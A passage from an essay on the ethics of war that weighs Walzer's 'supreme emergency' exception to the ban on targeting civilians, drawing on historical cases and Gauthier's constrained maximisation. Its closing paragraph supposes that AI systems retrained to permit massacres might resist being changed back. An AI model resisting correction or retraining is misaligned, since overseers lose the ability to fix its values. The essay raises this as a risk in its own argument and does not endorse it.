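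Even strikes on military targets can kill huge numbers of civilians, and if a missile base is next to a city, the difference between aiming at civilians and expecting their deaths may seem slight. Walzer therefore requires soldiers to accept extra danger to spare civilians. Leaders can also hide from a strike, and a threat to destroy a rival's weapons gives the rival a reason to use them first. The coalition would have to make its own forces able to survive a first strike, which costs more than threatening to massacre civilians.

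Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence, even though it threatened civilians. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," he wrote, in a passage that Hendrickson quotes in *In Defense of Realism*. A coalition with an absolute rule against threatening massacres cannot make such threats, but it may not need them if Lewis is right about how little it takes to deter an attacker.

### What keeping the rule earns

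A rule against atrocities also has practical benefits. Bellamy notes that even most realists, who think survival overrides morality in war, expect states to usually follow the rules because states want allies and hope their enemies will follow them too.

The war between Germany and the Soviet Union shows how an army's brutality can work against it. In 1941, German troops had orders to shoot captured Soviet political officers. German commanders complained that this made Soviet soldiers fight harder, and Hitler suspended the order in 1942. Some Ukrainians had welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin, but the occupiers' brutality turned many of them into enemies. In 1945, German soldiers often went to great lengths to surrender to the Americans or the British instead of the Soviets, whose revenge they feared. The benefits of restraint have limits, since the Soviet army took Berlin despite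 this fear.

Atrocities can also divide the side that commits them. During the Algerian war, the French army's use of torture helped it defeat the rebels in Algiers in 1957, but turned many people in France against the war. One general, Jacques de Bollardière, asked to give up his command in protest. A frightened public may instead come to support attacks on civilians. According to Bunk's *Defeating Death Only with Death*, the British were evenly divided in October 1940 over bombing German civilians. By April 1941, after months of German raids, 55% approved and 36% disapproved.

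Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation explains how people can benefit from keeping a rule. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others who will do the same, even when cheating them would bring a larger gain. As MacIntosh puts it in *Two Gauthiers?*, this disposition is rational because it gets a person the best result they can practically achieve in dealing with similar people. It helps them only if they can recognise one another, since otherwise a cheat could get the same benefits by pretending to share it.

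The prisoner's dilemma from the extortion experiments, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows how much recognition is necessary. Let *r* be the share of people who are constrained, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools one of them. People who recognise each other gain 2 points each over mutual defection. A successful cheat gains 4 points and the victim loses 1. Being constrained pays better when

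2*rp* > 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

If 90% of people are constrained, keeping the rule is worthwhile only when *p*, the chance of recognition, is at least about 2.1 times *q*, the chance of being fooled. The ratio must be at least 2.5 if half are constrained, and 6.5 if only 10% are. With a *p* of 60% and a *q* of 25%, the ratio is 2.4, so keeping the rule is worthwhile in the first population but not in the other two. A large coalition therefore needs a lower ratio than a small one, but a rival that gets better at lying can still make honesty not worthwhile.

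Carlsmith objects that Gauthier's theory gives the strong no reason to spare people who have nothing to offer. In his example, two men, Big and Little, can each give the other two happy days, but Big can have three by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, the theory lets him do it. Little could stand for a disabled person, an animal or anyone else too weak to be a useful partner. Gauthier's argument therefore works best among the powerful. A coalition that protects the powerless needs some other reason to do so, such as caring about them, and should not expect anything in return.

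### Whether to write an exception into the rule

Leaders may declare an emergency too early. Suppose two of every 100 crises are true supreme emergencies. If leaders recognise both but also declare an emergency in 10% of the other 98, about ten of their 12 declarations will be false alarms. Bellamy points out that Serb leaders in the 1990s could have used Walzer's argument, since they may have believed that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion.

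Walzer's conditions are also a poor fit for a contest over the long-run future. Any permanent loss could look catastrophic enough to justify an exception. But if a rival grows slightly faster every year, defeat may not become imminent until it is too late to prevent.

Defenders of the exception reply that clear conditions restrain leaders who might otherwise break the rule without limit. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, describes Walzer's version as "tightly cabined". *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists its requirements: a side must be the victim of aggression, be about to lose, and face widespread violations of basic human rights after defeat. Walzer's own conditions rule out the bombing of Dresden and Hiroshima. A coalition could add an expiry date and require other members' consent, although a fast attack might leave no time to ask them.

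Rivals can also exploit a rule they know to be absolute. They could put missile launchers under hospitals, or take hostages and advance behind them. But an absolute ban on aiming at civilians does not forbid every attack that endangers them. Bellamy argues that in a supreme emergency, an army may take greater risks with enemy civilians' lives as long as its targets are military. Allowing this makes human shields less useful but kills more civilians.

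Rivals can exploit an exception too. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a neutral version of the rule would also be available to one's enemies. A ruthless regime that is losing a war will surely consider its own defeat a catastrophe. If it expects the coalition to abandon all restraint when desperate, it also has a reason to strike first.

Finally, a coalition that copies enough of its rival's methods may lose the values it wanted to protect. Lewis doubts that we need a single verdict on people who do right but are prepared to do terrible wrong, because they can be good in some ways and wicked in others. Similarly, one breach need not destroy everything else a country values. Britain remained a democracy after bombing German cities and later accepted a 1977 treaty that bans the area bombing of cities. But Britain also continued the wartime bombing for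 about three years after the emergency had, in Walzer's view, ended.

If the coalition relied on AI systems and retrained them to be willing to commit massacres, breaking the rule could be harder to reverse, because the systems might resist being changed back. It would be safer to keep the ban in the systems' values and leave any exception to people, though people might be unable to act in time without AI systems willing to help.
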